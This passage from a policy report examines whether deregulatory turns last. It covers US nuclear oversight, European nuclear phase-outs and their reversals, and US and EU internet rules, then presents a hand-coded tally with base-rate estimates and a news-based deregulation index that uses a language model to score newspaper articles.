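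Scientists disagree about whether very low doses of radiation cause any harm. But the NRC's proposal keeps the model in which every dose adds some risk of cancer. If that model is right, ending the duty to reduce doses below the limit will reduce safety, though perhaps by so little that the savings are worth it.

More than 500 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 staff left in 2025, including the general counsel and many senior technical experts. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that most of the recent losses were voluntary retirements and that the agency had not used the ADVANCE Act's powers to hire directly or offer higher pay. Licensing has nevertheless become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. At a 2026 hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee,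 one senator welcomed a revision of the reactor inspection program that would save staff and money.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says Trump's orders have compromised the NRC's political independence, partly because the White House now reviews the commission's rules. Nieh told Murphy that the commission still makes its own decisions. He may be right about its decisions so far, but commissioners who know the president can dismiss them are in a weaker position than those who voted in 2019.

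### Phase-outs and returns abroad

Germany's loosening was the shortest. A 2002 law limited each reactor to about 32 years of operation. A law passed under Angela Merkel's government, which took effect in December 2010, extended that by eight years for the oldest plants and 14 for the rest. Days after the Fukushima accident the following March, Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest plants offline. By August a new law had closed eight of the 17 reactors for good and set closing dates for the others. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

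Germany reversed course because the public and its politicians changed how much risk they would accept, and the reversal had little to do with any new fault in the plants. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety advisers reported that German plants were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been.

Italy closed its last reactors by 1990, after referendums that followed the Chernobyl disaster. Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to bring nuclear power back, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in a June 2011 referendum. Campaigners had begun organizing the referendum before Fukushima, though the accident probably helped turnout pass the 50% needed to make the result binding. Giorgia Meloni's government began another attempt in 2025, with a bill to allow new reactors.

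Sweden took thirty years to reverse its nuclear phase-out, and the reversal has lasted. After a referendum in 1980, parliament promised to close every reactor by 2010. It later dropped the deadline, and only two of the twelve reactors had closed by 2010. In June of that year, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let owners replace the remaining ten. That law survived a change of government in 2014, and since January 2024 owners have been allowed to build more than ten reactors and use new sites. But low electricity prices and a tax on reactors helped persuade owners to close four reactors between 2015 and 2020, twice as many as had closed during the three decades of the official phase-out.

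Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close its seven reactors after 40 years each. Parliament postponed some of the closures and repealed the phase-out in May 2025. Two reactors closed later that year anyway, because preparing an old reactor to run for another decade takes years of planning and investment. That left two in operation.

Japan had 54 reactors before the 2011 accident, and the agency that regulated them belonged to the ministry that promoted them. In September 2012 a new, independent regulator replaced that agency, much as the NRC had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission. The new regulator imposed tougher standards on earthquakes, tsunamis and power failures in 2013, and no reactor ran for almost two years. The first restarted in August 2015, and about fifteen had restarted by early 2026.

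In 2023 the Japanese parliament loosened the 60-year limit on a reactor's life by letting owners exclude some of the years it spent shut down. One of the regulator's five commissioners opposed the change. The safety standards have weakened less than the age limit. In 2024 the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first such refusal under the new standards.

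| What the government loosened | Safety or permission | Instrument | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor oversight, 2000 | Safety | Agency program | Still in place | Still in place | Still in place |
| Planned US flood and earthquake protection, 2019 | Safety | Agency rule | Not restored | Due in 2029 | Due in 2039 |
| US licensing fees and mission, 2024 | Mostly permission | Statute | Due in 2028 | Due in 2034 | Due in 2044 |
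| US safety rules, staffing and independence, 2025 | Safety | Executive order, agency rules, dismissals | Due in 2029 | Due in 2035 | Due in 2045 |
| Italian ban on new plants, 2009 | Permission | Statute | Ban restored by referendum, 2011 | Ban still in place | Due in 2029 |
| German reactor lifetimes, 2010 | Permission | Statute | Limits restored by statute, 2011 | Limits still in place | Due in 2030 |
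| Swedish ban on replacing reactors, 2010 | Permission | Statute | Still lifted | Still lifted | Due in 2030 |
| Japanese limit on reactor lifetimes, 2023 | Mostly permission | Statute | Due in 2027 | Due in 2033 | Due in 2043 |
| Belgian phase-out, 2025 | Permission | Statute | Due in 2029 | Due in 2035 | Due in 2045 |

Only four of these nine swings are at least ten years old. Two of those four lasted. The other two ended within about two years, but the same accident helped to end both, so they are weaker evidence than two independent reversals would be.

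### What a change in the law can't bring back

Closing a reactor takes days, but building one can take more than a decade. A ban that lasts only a few years can therefore have effects after it ends, as some executive orders did after presidents revoked them.

How much of a closed nuclear plant survives depends on what its owners do after closure. American companies have been working to reopen plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa that closed between 2019 and 2022, which is possible because most of the equipment is still there. In Germany, owners have been dismantling their plants, and they demolished the cooling towers at Grafenrheinfeld in 2024 and at Gundremmingen in 2025. Once a plant's reactor has been dismantled, repealing the phase-out would only allow a company to build a new one.

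Skills disappear too. When American utilities returned to building in the 2010s, they found too few suppliers and skilled workers. They had applied to build 28 reactors by 2010 but completed only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. Cheap natural gas ended many of the other projects. Vogtle's builders also needed 180 design changes, and each had to go through the NRC's amendment process.

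The regulator's expertise is also slow to rebuild. The NRC added roughly 180 staff a year between 2005 and 2010, growing from about 3,100 to more than 4,000 while its budget rose by about half. At that pace, it would need almost three years to replace the 500 people it recently lost, and longer to replace their experience.

Looser safety rules can be just as hard to reverse once companies have built reactors under them. The NRC generally can't impose a new requirement on an existing plant unless the change is necessary for adequate protection, or the agency shows that it would make the plant substantially safer and justify the cost. Trump's order also tells the agency to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes during construction. A later commission could restore the old standards for new applicants but might still have to leave many existing reactors as they are. American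 reactors can run for up to 80 years.

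## What became of rollbacks in internet regulation?

American internet companies, like older reactors, have benefited from rules set when they were new. In the 1990s the federal government chose to regulate them lightly, and much of that approach remains in place. The government had few internet rules to loosen at the time, so it was mostly deciding not to start regulating, and the clearer rollbacks came later.

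### The settlement of the 1990s

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave services a reason to stop moderating. Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230, which generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post and lets them remove posts without losing that protection.

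Section 230 was part of the Communications Decency Act, which also made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions because they restricted too much lawful speech between adults. Section 230 survived, so internet companies kept its liability protection.

A few days later, Bill Clinton's administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. The first of its five principles, which Rinehart (2024) quotes in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, was that "the private sector should lead." Governments were to encourage self-regulation, avoid new taxes and keep any necessary laws simple. They were also to review older telephone and broadcasting rules that might not suit the internet. The framework was only a statement of policy, and Clinton made exceptions. In 1998 he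 signed a law requiring websites to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13.

Section 230 has lasted thirty years with few changes. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, and a 2025 law requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. The 1997 ruling also stands, although in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The preference for self-regulation has weakened much more, mainly because states have passed their own laws.

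Unlike the policies in the referendum data, Section 230 has lasted while attention to it grew. According to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, many Democrats wanted to narrow the protection so that platforms would remove more harmful material, while many Republicans wanted to narrow it because they thought platforms already removed too much. This disagreement is a likely reason the law has lasted, because even a majority that dislikes it may be unable to agree on a replacement.

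Rinehart thinks the light approach helped American internet companies flourish, and regrets that support for it has collapsed. In October 2024 he found it "inconceivable" that any leader would call for another framework like Clinton's. Three months later, Donald Trump ordered officials to remove restrictions on AI, so the political mood of 2024 was a poor predictor of policy even in the following year.

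### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms. A provider that also sells films, for example, shouldn't slow down a rival's films or charge the rival for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted net neutrality rules in 2010, 2015 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025).

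The FCC's power to make such rules depends on how it classifies broadband. Under the Communications Act, it can regulate a "telecommunications service" closely, much as it regulated telephone companies, but has little power over an "information service". In 2014, a court threw out most of the 2010 rules because the FCC had classified broadband as an information service.

In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband from an information service to a telecommunications service and issued net neutrality rules. In December 2017, with a Republican majority, it reversed the classification and repealed the rules, effective June 2018. In April 2024, with a Democratic majority, it reversed itself again. Congress had not changed the definitions of the two services since 1996.

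The 2024 rules never took effect. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit suspended them that summer and struck them down on January 2, 2025. On August 8, the FCC removed them from its rulebook in the notice *Delete, Delete, Delete; Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet* (2025). The same day, Free Press's *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) announced that the rules' defenders would not appeal.

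Protection returned to the federal rulebook in 2024, a little over six years after the repeal, but no internet user had it for even a day. By the definition used here, that does not count as a federal restoration.

### Why the swing stopped

For forty years American courts reviewed many agency decisions under the doctrine of Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have preferred another. In 2005 the Supreme Court used this doctrine to uphold the FCC's decision to treat cable broadband as an information service. The Court added that the agency could change its interpretation if it gave adequate reasons.

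Because the statute was ambiguous enough to support two reasonable interpretations, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2015 rules and later most of their repeal, without having to decide which of the FCC's interpretations was correct. This let each new FCC majority change the rules again.

In June 2024, two months after the FCC reinstated the net neutrality rules, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. Under that doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now have to decide for themselves which interpretation is best, and once a court has done so, the agency can't adopt another, even a reasonable one.

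The Sixth Circuit classified broadband as an "information service", which the statute defines as offering a capability for acquiring, storing and retrieving information, among other things. The judges thought broadband providers plainly offered that by connecting people to websites. They wrote that the new approach meant "we can end the FCC's vacillations."

The end of judicial deference to agencies doesn't automatically favor deregulation. Deregulation prevailed in this case because one court interpreted a statutory definition to mean that broadband was not a telecommunications service. If the court had decided that it was, the FCC would have found it much harder to repeal the rules again.

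Restoring old rules may still have become riskier than keeping them. The Congressional Research Service notes that specific agency orders upheld under the old deference doctrine may be safe from new challenges, but that new orders won't be, even if they rest on a legal theory that courts once accepted. If an administration repeals a long-standing rule that a court had approved, a later administration that wants it back has to issue a new order and defend it without that deference.

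The question isn't fully settled. Andrew Jay Schwartzman, a lawyer for one of the groups that declined to appeal, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) that the ruling conflicted with those of two other appeals courts. He expected a later case to reach the Supreme Court. Congress could also settle it with a new definition. Some bills would have written basic net neutrality rules into law while denying the FCC its broader telecommunications powers, and a 2022 bill would have granted those powers outright, but none passed. Brookings had warned in 2020 that reinterpreting old statutes was bound to provoke legal fights and that the FCC's authority for the 2015 rules was not at all clear.

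### The broadband privacy rule

Internet providers can see which websites their customers visit. In October 2016 the FCC adopted a rule requiring them to get customers' permission before using or selling browsing histories and other sensitive data. Republicans in Congress objected that websites such as Google and Facebook, which collected similar information, would face looser rules. Congress cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act, and Trump signed the resolution on April 3, 2017, less than eleven weeks after taking office.

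The permission requirement had not yet taken effect, so customers lost a protection they had been promised but never had. Some older oversight soon returned when the FCC repealed net neutrality. The Federal Trade Commission, which punishes companies for deceiving consumers, can't regulate telecommunications carriers, so it had lost authority over broadband providers when the FCC classified them as carriers in 2015. The repeal restored that authority. The trade commission could then act if a provider broke its own privacy promises, but it had no general rule requiring permission.

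Maine passed the closest replacement in 2019, a law requiring internet providers to get customers' permission before using or selling their data. It took effect in July 2020 and applies in a state of about 1.4 million people.

In 2017, a California bill to copy the FCC's rule stalled in the legislature. The following June, legislators replaced its text with a general privacy law and passed it, hoping to head off a stricter ballot measure. The law gives people the right to stop businesses from selling their data, but in most cases they have to ask. This protects browsing histories less than the FCC's rule, which required companies to get consent first. However, the California law covers far more companies, including websites, which the FCC could not regulate.

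By the start of 2026, about twenty states had passed general privacy laws, most of them built around a similar right to opt out. These laws restore at best some of the lost protections for the customers they cover, and people in other states still rely mainly on the Federal Trade Commission. The FCC has tried to bring back only the part of the rule on reporting data breaches.

State laws can also make it harder to restore federal rules. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor. One obstacle was that it would have overridden much of California's privacy law, which the state's leaders and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, wanted to protect.

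### The internet tax moratorium

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 stopped states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It also barred them from taxing online purchases more heavily than the same purchases in a shop. Thirteen states that already taxed access could continue to do so.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, Congress extended the ban eight times. The early extensions lasted years, though the ban lapsed for about thirteen months before the 2004 extension. By 2014 Congress was attaching short renewals to spending bills, and one in December 2015 lasted only 11 days. Barack Obama signed the permanent version on February 24, 2016, as part of a trade enforcement law. Lake Tahoe News (2016) reported that 49 Republican and 26 Democratic senators supported it.

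Congress also expanded the ban over time. In 2004 it added broadband over telephone lines, which some states had been taxing as a telecommunications service, but let states still tax internet phone calls. In 2007 it barred states that had repealed their old taxes from reinstating them. By 2016 only seven states still taxed internet access, raising $563 million a year, and the permanent law required them to stop by the end of June 2020.

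The moratorium's expiry date seems to have done it little harm, even though its supporters had to win again at each renewal. A member of Congress who opposed renewal risked blame for a new tax on millions of household bills, while the states' losses were harder to see. One estimate put those losses at up to $6.5 billion a year, assuming that every state and local government would have applied its sales tax to internet access.

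The ban is poorly targeted as a subsidy. Poor households are less likely to be online, but in 2013 only about 6% of people who stayed offline gave cost as the reason. Most of the benefit therefore probably goes to people who would have paid for internet access anyway. On the separate issue of online shopping, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that states could require out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax.

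| What the government loosened | Instrument | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal net neutrality rules, December 2017 | Agency rule | Not restored federally; state laws in force in California and elsewhere | Due in 2027 | Due in 2037 |
| Federal broadband privacy rule, April 2017 | Congressional Review Act | Not restored federally; partly restored in some states | Due in 2027 | Due in 2037 |
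| State power to tax internet access, October 1998 | Temporary statute, permanent since 2016 | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |

### The European contrast

The European Union was adding internet rules while the United States was removing its own. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, sets conditions for almost every organization that handles personal data. Two laws passed in 2022 gave online platforms new duties, with stricter ones for the largest companies, and both applied in full by early 2024.

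In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify these and other digital laws. The Commission said the amendments were technical and would preserve the standard of protection, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

The most disputed change was to the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and sends the records to a company that doesn't have the key. Under the Commission's proposal, the records might no longer count as personal data for the company, although the hospital could still identify every patient. The GDPR would then not apply to the company's use of them.

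Europe's data protection authorities backed some of the simplification in February 2026 but firmly opposed this change, as did national governments. The digital rights group EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), welcomed an early compromise that removed several of the proposals it considered most dangerous, but still wanted the whole package rejected. On October 21, 2026, the governments agreed on a negotiating position that kept the existing definition. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the governments would let websites measure their audiences or check a device's security without asking for cookie consent. The governments also rejected a single European portal for reporting cyber incidents.

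The European Parliament still had to agree on its position before negotiations could begin. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, the German news site Netzpolitik's coverage of the package, still described the GDPR changes as plans. A year after the proposal, the EU had adopted none of the package's data protection changes.

Coffee's observation about financial rules, that no single election can turn the European Union around, also fits internet rules. In the United States, by contrast, a new majority cancelled the broadband privacy rule within weeks in 2017 and net neutrality by the end of the year. The European Commission's most far-reaching proposed change to the GDPR lost the support of national governments before negotiations started. The wider package is still pending, and if it passes, the same slow process will make it hard to undo.

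### States as substitutes

California passed its own net neutrality law in September 2018, and the Justice Department sued the same day. The state held off enforcement until the Biden administration dropped the case, and the law took effect in March 2021, almost three years after the federal rules ended. According to van Schewick's *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (2026), AT&T and Verizon then stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data limits. AT&T ended the practice in other states too, saying that the internet doesn't recognize state borders, so a law covering about an eighth of Americans also affected customers elsewhere.

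The federal repeal had made this possible. Courts have held that the FCC can't override state broadband laws where it has no authority to regulate broadband itself, and it gave up most of that authority when it classified broadband as an information service. A cable industry trade group disagreed in September 2026, arguing that the FCC could still stop states from regulating broadband prices, as Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reported.

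The second Trump administration has used federal grants to limit state enforcement of net neutrality. In 2021 Congress created a program of roughly $42 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. In November 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which distributes the money, issued new terms that bar states that accept a grant from enforcing net neutrality or price rules against any provider that receives a share. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) defends the condition as a way to keep the new networks financially viable.

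The exemption covers a provider's whole business in the state, including areas where it gets no federal money. Van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who opposes the condition, says the exemption would last fourteen years in California and protect three of the state's four main home internet companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* reported that NTIA's head had earlier described the exemption as lasting for the program's construction period, about four years for each provider.

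California accepted its $1.4 billion federal broadband grant on November 2, 2026, the last state to do so, but told the federal government that it had not agreed to ignore its own laws. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040 (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). NTIA replied to California that the grant terms were the entire agreement (The Dispute Index, 2026, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*). California says it won't sign contracts with providers until the two sides resolve their disagreements, so for now the net neutrality condition is delaying the money as well as threatening the state's law.

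New York faces a similar conflict over its law requiring large providers to offer poor households a plan for $20 a month or less. State officials said every provider must still obey the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*.

States have therefore been useful substitutes where the federal government withdrew without blocking them. They could not step in on internet taxes because Congress had barred them from acting, and that bar is still in place twenty-eight years later. Some members of Congress have proposed a similar bar on state AI laws. Estimates of how soon protection will return after a federal rollback should account for whether the government also blocked the states, either by statute or through conditions on federal funding that states find hard to refuse.

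### Rules that never took effect

Many of the rollbacks in internet regulation affected measures that were not yet in effect. The privacy rule's main requirement and the 2024 net neutrality rules never took effect, and in 1998 thirty-seven states had no tax on internet access to give up.

Campaigning for a rule that was never in force is harder than campaigning to restore one that was. When Anne Gorsuch stopped enforcing pollution laws, her opponents could point to case files, former inspectors and an earlier level of enforcement. Customers whose internet provider sells their browsing history cannot remember a time when it needed their permission, and no agency has records of how well such a rule worked. Supporters of the rule have to argue from predictions, and companies have already built businesses on selling the data.

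Rules that never took effect can also distort the base rate. Counting the privacy rule as a deregulatory turn adds a case in which there was little working protection to restore, but leaving out all such rules would hide some of governments' most lasting choices. In 2017 the European Commission proposed stricter privacy rules for cookies and online messages, then abandoned them after eight years of disagreement. A count of repealed laws would miss that decision, even though websites and messaging companies avoided the stricter rules just as they would have if the EU had passed and then repealed them.

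## Counted together, how often did deregulatory turns last?

Twelve of the better-known deregulatory turns in environmental, financial, nuclear and internet policy are at least four years old, which is enough for a rough base rate. The count below is original to this report and only illustrative, because the cases are few and hand-picked. It leaves out turns that began in 2025 because they are less than four years old.

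### Coding rules

Each turn starts when a loosening law passed or, if no law was involved, when officials began to loosen the rules. The codes show how much protection people had in effect 4, 10 and 20 years later, whatever provided it. A replacement rule that never took effect doesn't count. State laws count as partial restoration if they gave millions of people roughly the old protection. If a government restored a protection and later loosened it again, the second loosening counts as a new turn and doesn't change the first turn's row. A blank means the turn had not reached that anniversary by December 2026.

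| Deregulatory turn | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA staffing and enforcement, 1981 | Partly restored | Restored | Restored |
| EPA budget riders, 1995 | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Environmental rollbacks, 2017 | Partly restored | | |
| Capital and lending limits for thrifts, 1980–1982 | Not restored | Restored | Restored |
| Separation of commercial and investment banking, 1999 | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |
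| Authority to regulate swaps, 2000 | Not restored | Partly restored | Restored |
| Dodd-Frank standards for mid-sized banks, 2018 | Not restored | | |
| US nuclear oversight, 2000 | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |
| German limits on reactor lifetimes, 2010 | Restored | Restored | |
| State power to tax internet access, 1998 | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Partly restored | | |
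| Broadband privacy, 2017 | Not restored | | |

Several of these classifications were close calls. Net neutrality counts as partly restored because of California's law, but broadband privacy does not, because the only law close to the lost rule was in Maine, which has too few people to qualify. Swaps regulation counts as only partly restored at ten years because regulators had not yet written most of the new rules.

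The budget riders count as a restored case because little of the proposed rollback survived the final negotiations. According to the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, negotiators dropped the wetlands rider, raised the EPA's funding to $6.5 billion and let the president waive other riders. The EPA's later decline in staff came mostly after 2005, so it doesn't change that classification.

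### How many were still in effect?

The answer depends on whether partially restoring regulation counts as ending a deregulatory turn. With so few cases, the percentages are also more useful with a measure of their uncertainty. If three out of three turns had lasted, the share would be 100%, but a fourth might still not last.

The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, deals with this by adding two imaginary cases, one that lasted and one that didn't. If k of n turns lasted, the estimated chance that the next one will last is (k+1)/(n+2). The rule assumes that, before anyone looked at the cases, every possible rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. The same assumption gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. (The probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters k+1 and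 n−k+1.)

For example, if 6 of 12 turns lasted, the estimate is 7/14, or one half, and the 90% range runs from about 0.29 to 0.71. The four-year tally would match this example if broadband privacy counted as partly restored.

| Years since the turn began | Turns old enough | Still in effect if partial restoration ends a turn | Estimate (90% range) | Still in effect if only full restoration ends a turn | Estimate (90% range) |
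|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 57% (35–78%) | 10 (83%) | 79% (59–93%) |
| 10 | 8 | 3 (38%) | 40% (17–66%) | 4 (50%) | 50% (25–75%) |
| 20 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 44% (19–71%) | 3 (43%) | 44% (19–71%) |

How partial restoration is counted changes the result by 25 percentage points at four years. It makes no difference at twenty years, because by then every turn in the tally had either ended completely or not ended at all.

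If partial restoration ends a turn, the share still in effect rises from 38% at ten years to 43% at twenty. It rises only because the German case isn't twenty years old and drops out of the count, not because any ended turn came back. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids this problem. Seven of the twelve turns lasted at least four years, and three of the five survivors old enough to check lasted at least ten, which gives 35% at ten years (7/12 × 3/5). All three were still in effect at twenty years, so the estimate stays at 35%. If only full restoration ends a turn, the same method gives 56% at ten years and 42% at twenty.

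Most of the endings therefore came early, as did most of the late adoptions in the referendum data. But only three turns show what happens after the first decade. None of the three ended in its second decade, but the rule of succession still gives a 20% chance that a turn that has lasted ten years will end within the next ten.

### Airlines, trucks and railroads

Transport is the best-known American deregulation, and leaving it out considerably lowers the share of deregulatory turns that lasted. Until the late 1970s, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airline fares and routes, and the Interstate Commerce Commission did much the same for trucks and railroads. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 passed the Senate by 83 votes to 9 and the House by 363 to 8. Laws on trucking and railroads followed in 1980. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate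 Commerce Commission about a decade later. TR News' *40 Years of Transportation Deregulation* (2018) calls the airline law the turning point in more than 90 years of federal intervention in the industry. The old controls had not returned after 4, 10 or 20 years.

The table shows how adding transport and making some other changes would affect the results. Here partial restoration ends a turn.

| Change to the list | Still in effect after 10 years | Still in effect after 20 years |
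|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Add airlines, trucking and rail as three turns | 6 of 11 (55%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Add them as one turn | 4 of 9 (44%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Add US deposit-rate ceilings (1980), Italian reactors (2009) and Swedish reactors (2010) | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Leave out the budget riders | 3 of 7 (43%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Combine the bank and swaps laws of 1999 and 2000 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
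| Leave out nuclear oversight and internet taxes | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The twenty-year share depends on how the transport laws are counted. Econlib's *Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* lists separate acts on railroads in 1976 and 1980, on trucking and household movers in 1980, and on buses soon afterwards. Counting these five and the airline law as separate lasting turns would raise the share to 9 of 13, or 69%. The same history could therefore support a figure of 50%, 60% or 69%.

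Transport may not belong in the count. The laws of 1978 and 1980 mainly removed government control over prices and who could enter the business. A separate agency already handled airline safety, and it survived. A forecast of whether a safety rule will return should probably exclude these cases, though they are very relevant to a forecast about price controls.

By the same reasoning, two of the three turns that lasted twenty years are doubtful examples of lost protection. The internet tax moratorium took revenue from states but removed no one's protection, and it is unclear whether the change in nuclear oversight made the public less safe. Without those two, only one of the remaining five turns lasted, the end of the separation between commercial and investment banking. The rule of succession puts that rate at 29%, with a 90% range of 6% to 58%. This is the best argument in the tally for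 expecting lost protections to return, but it is weak because it drops cases after their outcomes were known and because the remaining five include the riders, which barely took effect.

### What a hand-picked list leaves out

People remember reversals that came with a scandal or a crash. A slow loss of protection is much less memorable, so it seldom appears on a list like this one.

The EPA lost 2,246 positions between 1980 and 1983, and the fight over Anne Gorsuch's leadership is still famous. By its own figures, the agency lost 2,634 between 2011 and 2015, from a higher starting point, yet hardly anyone describes those years as deregulation. The later figures include some temporary jobs paid for by the 2009 stimulus law, so part of the decline was inevitable, but the staff had not recovered by 2021. If the rest of the decline was deliberate, it was a deregulatory turn that lasted ten years,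 and including it would raise the share of turns that lasted that long from 3 of 8 to 4 of 9.

Selection also affects individual rows. The 2017 environmental row covers nearly 100 rollbacks but is coded from eight prominent ones. *Resilience of environmental policy amidst the rise of conservative populism* reports that lawsuits had reinstated only a handful of the old rules by August 2020, including one on mining in Alaska's Bristol Bay. *Global climate governance remains resilient under Trump 2.0* describes many of the first Trump administration's climate measures as largely reversible by its successors. Both may be right, since a rule that a later administration could restore may stay repealed if nobody makes restoring it a priority.

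Relying on famous cases could greatly overstate how often governments restore rules they have rolled back. In a hypothetical set of 100 rollbacks, 20 are famous and 80 are obscure. If governments restore the rules in 60% of the famous cases and 10% of the obscure ones, the overall rate is 20% (12 + 8 out of 100). A historian working from memory would recall mostly famous cases and put the rate near 60%.

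On balance, the tally probably makes deregulation look less durable than it is, although some lasting cases, most notably airlines, are famous too and partly offset this bias.

### Twelve turns are not twelve independent cases

Credible intervals like those above assume that the outcomes are independent, which is clearly wrong here. Eleven of the twelve turns are American. Four began in 2017 or 2018, under the same president, and the 2020 election affected several of them at once. The officials it brought in restored environmental rules and dropped the federal lawsuit against California's net neutrality law.

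The three turns that lasted twenty years all began between 1998 and 2000, when Bill Clinton was president and Republicans controlled Congress. The three transport laws date from Jimmy Carter's last three years in office. The six durable turns could therefore reflect only two periods in which both parties wanted less regulation.

A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how much information is lost when outcomes are correlated. If twelve turns fell into three groups of four, and outcomes within each group had a correlation of 0.3, they would contain about as much information as six independent turns (12 ÷ [1 + 3 × 0.3] ≈ 6.3). If half the turns lasted, the 90% range would be 23% to 77% for six independent turns, compared with 29% to 71% for twelve. The 0.3 is a guess, and twelve cases are too few to estimate it.

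Abiad and Mody (2005), in *Financial Reform*, scored 35 economies every year from 1973 to 1996 on six kinds of financial control, such as limits on interest rates and on moving money abroad. Each control received 0 to 3 points, with 3 meaning fully liberalized. Governments changed nothing in more than 76% of the yearly observations, liberalized in about 20%, and tightened controls again in less than 4%. Only two of those reversals were large, in Argentina in 1982 and Venezuela in 1994.

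On this evidence, financial liberalization lasted much better than the American tally suggests. But most of the controls resembled airline fare regulation more than bank capital requirements. The countries also weren't independent cases, because neighbors tended to liberalize at about the same time. Reversals were more common during banking crises, at 9.5% of observations compared with 2.3% outside them.

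Restored regulation may not last either, but the tally can't show this because it counts a later loosening as a new turn. In *Financial crises and liberalization*, Saka, Campos and colleagues (2020) extended similar scores to 2015 and to more than 90 countries. Governments tightened financial controls in the first two years after a banking crisis started, then began to liberalize again and took another two to four years to catch up with other countries. The researchers did not find enough evidence of this pattern within the European Union.

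Averages like these can hide differences between rules. *Financial re‑regulation since the global crisis*, an OECD working paper that extended the same kind of scores from 2006 to 2015, found that governments had strengthened bank supervision over the period. In the American tally, the protections restored for thrifts and swaps were still in place twenty years after the original deregulatory turns. Governments probably drop emergency controls fairly quickly once a crisis passes but keep new supervisory powers for longer.

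### A deregulation index built from news

One way to reduce selection bias is to use a fixed procedure to find the cases. In *Quantifying Deregulation and its Economic Effects*, Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello (2026) built an index that could be used this way, though they mainly wanted to measure how deregulation affects investment and growth. Both work at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper doesn't represent the Board's views.

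They searched about 2.5 million *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2025 by keyword and selected some 611,000 that might discuss regulation. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then scored each article from 0 to 1 based on its first 3,000 characters. A passing mention of deregulation scores 0.2, several paragraphs of executives calling for looser rules score 0.6, and a major article about a newly enacted federal law scores 1. Articles about stricter regulation score 0.

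The index for each day is the sum of these scores divided by the number of articles the newspaper published. If the paper published 100 articles, and one scored 1 and two scored 0.2 each, the index would be 0.014 (1.4 ÷ 100). The economists then rescaled the series so that its average from 1960 to 2019 was 100.

The model's scores matched human judgment fairly well. On 455 articles, they had a correlation of 0.69 with the average human score, only slightly below the human readers' correlation of 0.72 with one another. Similar indexes from the *Washington Post* and *Chicago Tribune* had correlations above 0.90 with the original, according to slides that Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello presented in May 2026.

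The keyword search is a weaker point. It rejected about 1.9 million articles, and in a sample of 2,000 of them, 0.4% discussed deregulation, compared with 5.4% of the articles it selected. At those rates, it would have found about 33,000 relevant articles and missed roughly 7,600, nearly one in five of the total. The economists say the missed articles follow a similar pattern over time, but the sample contained only eight of them.

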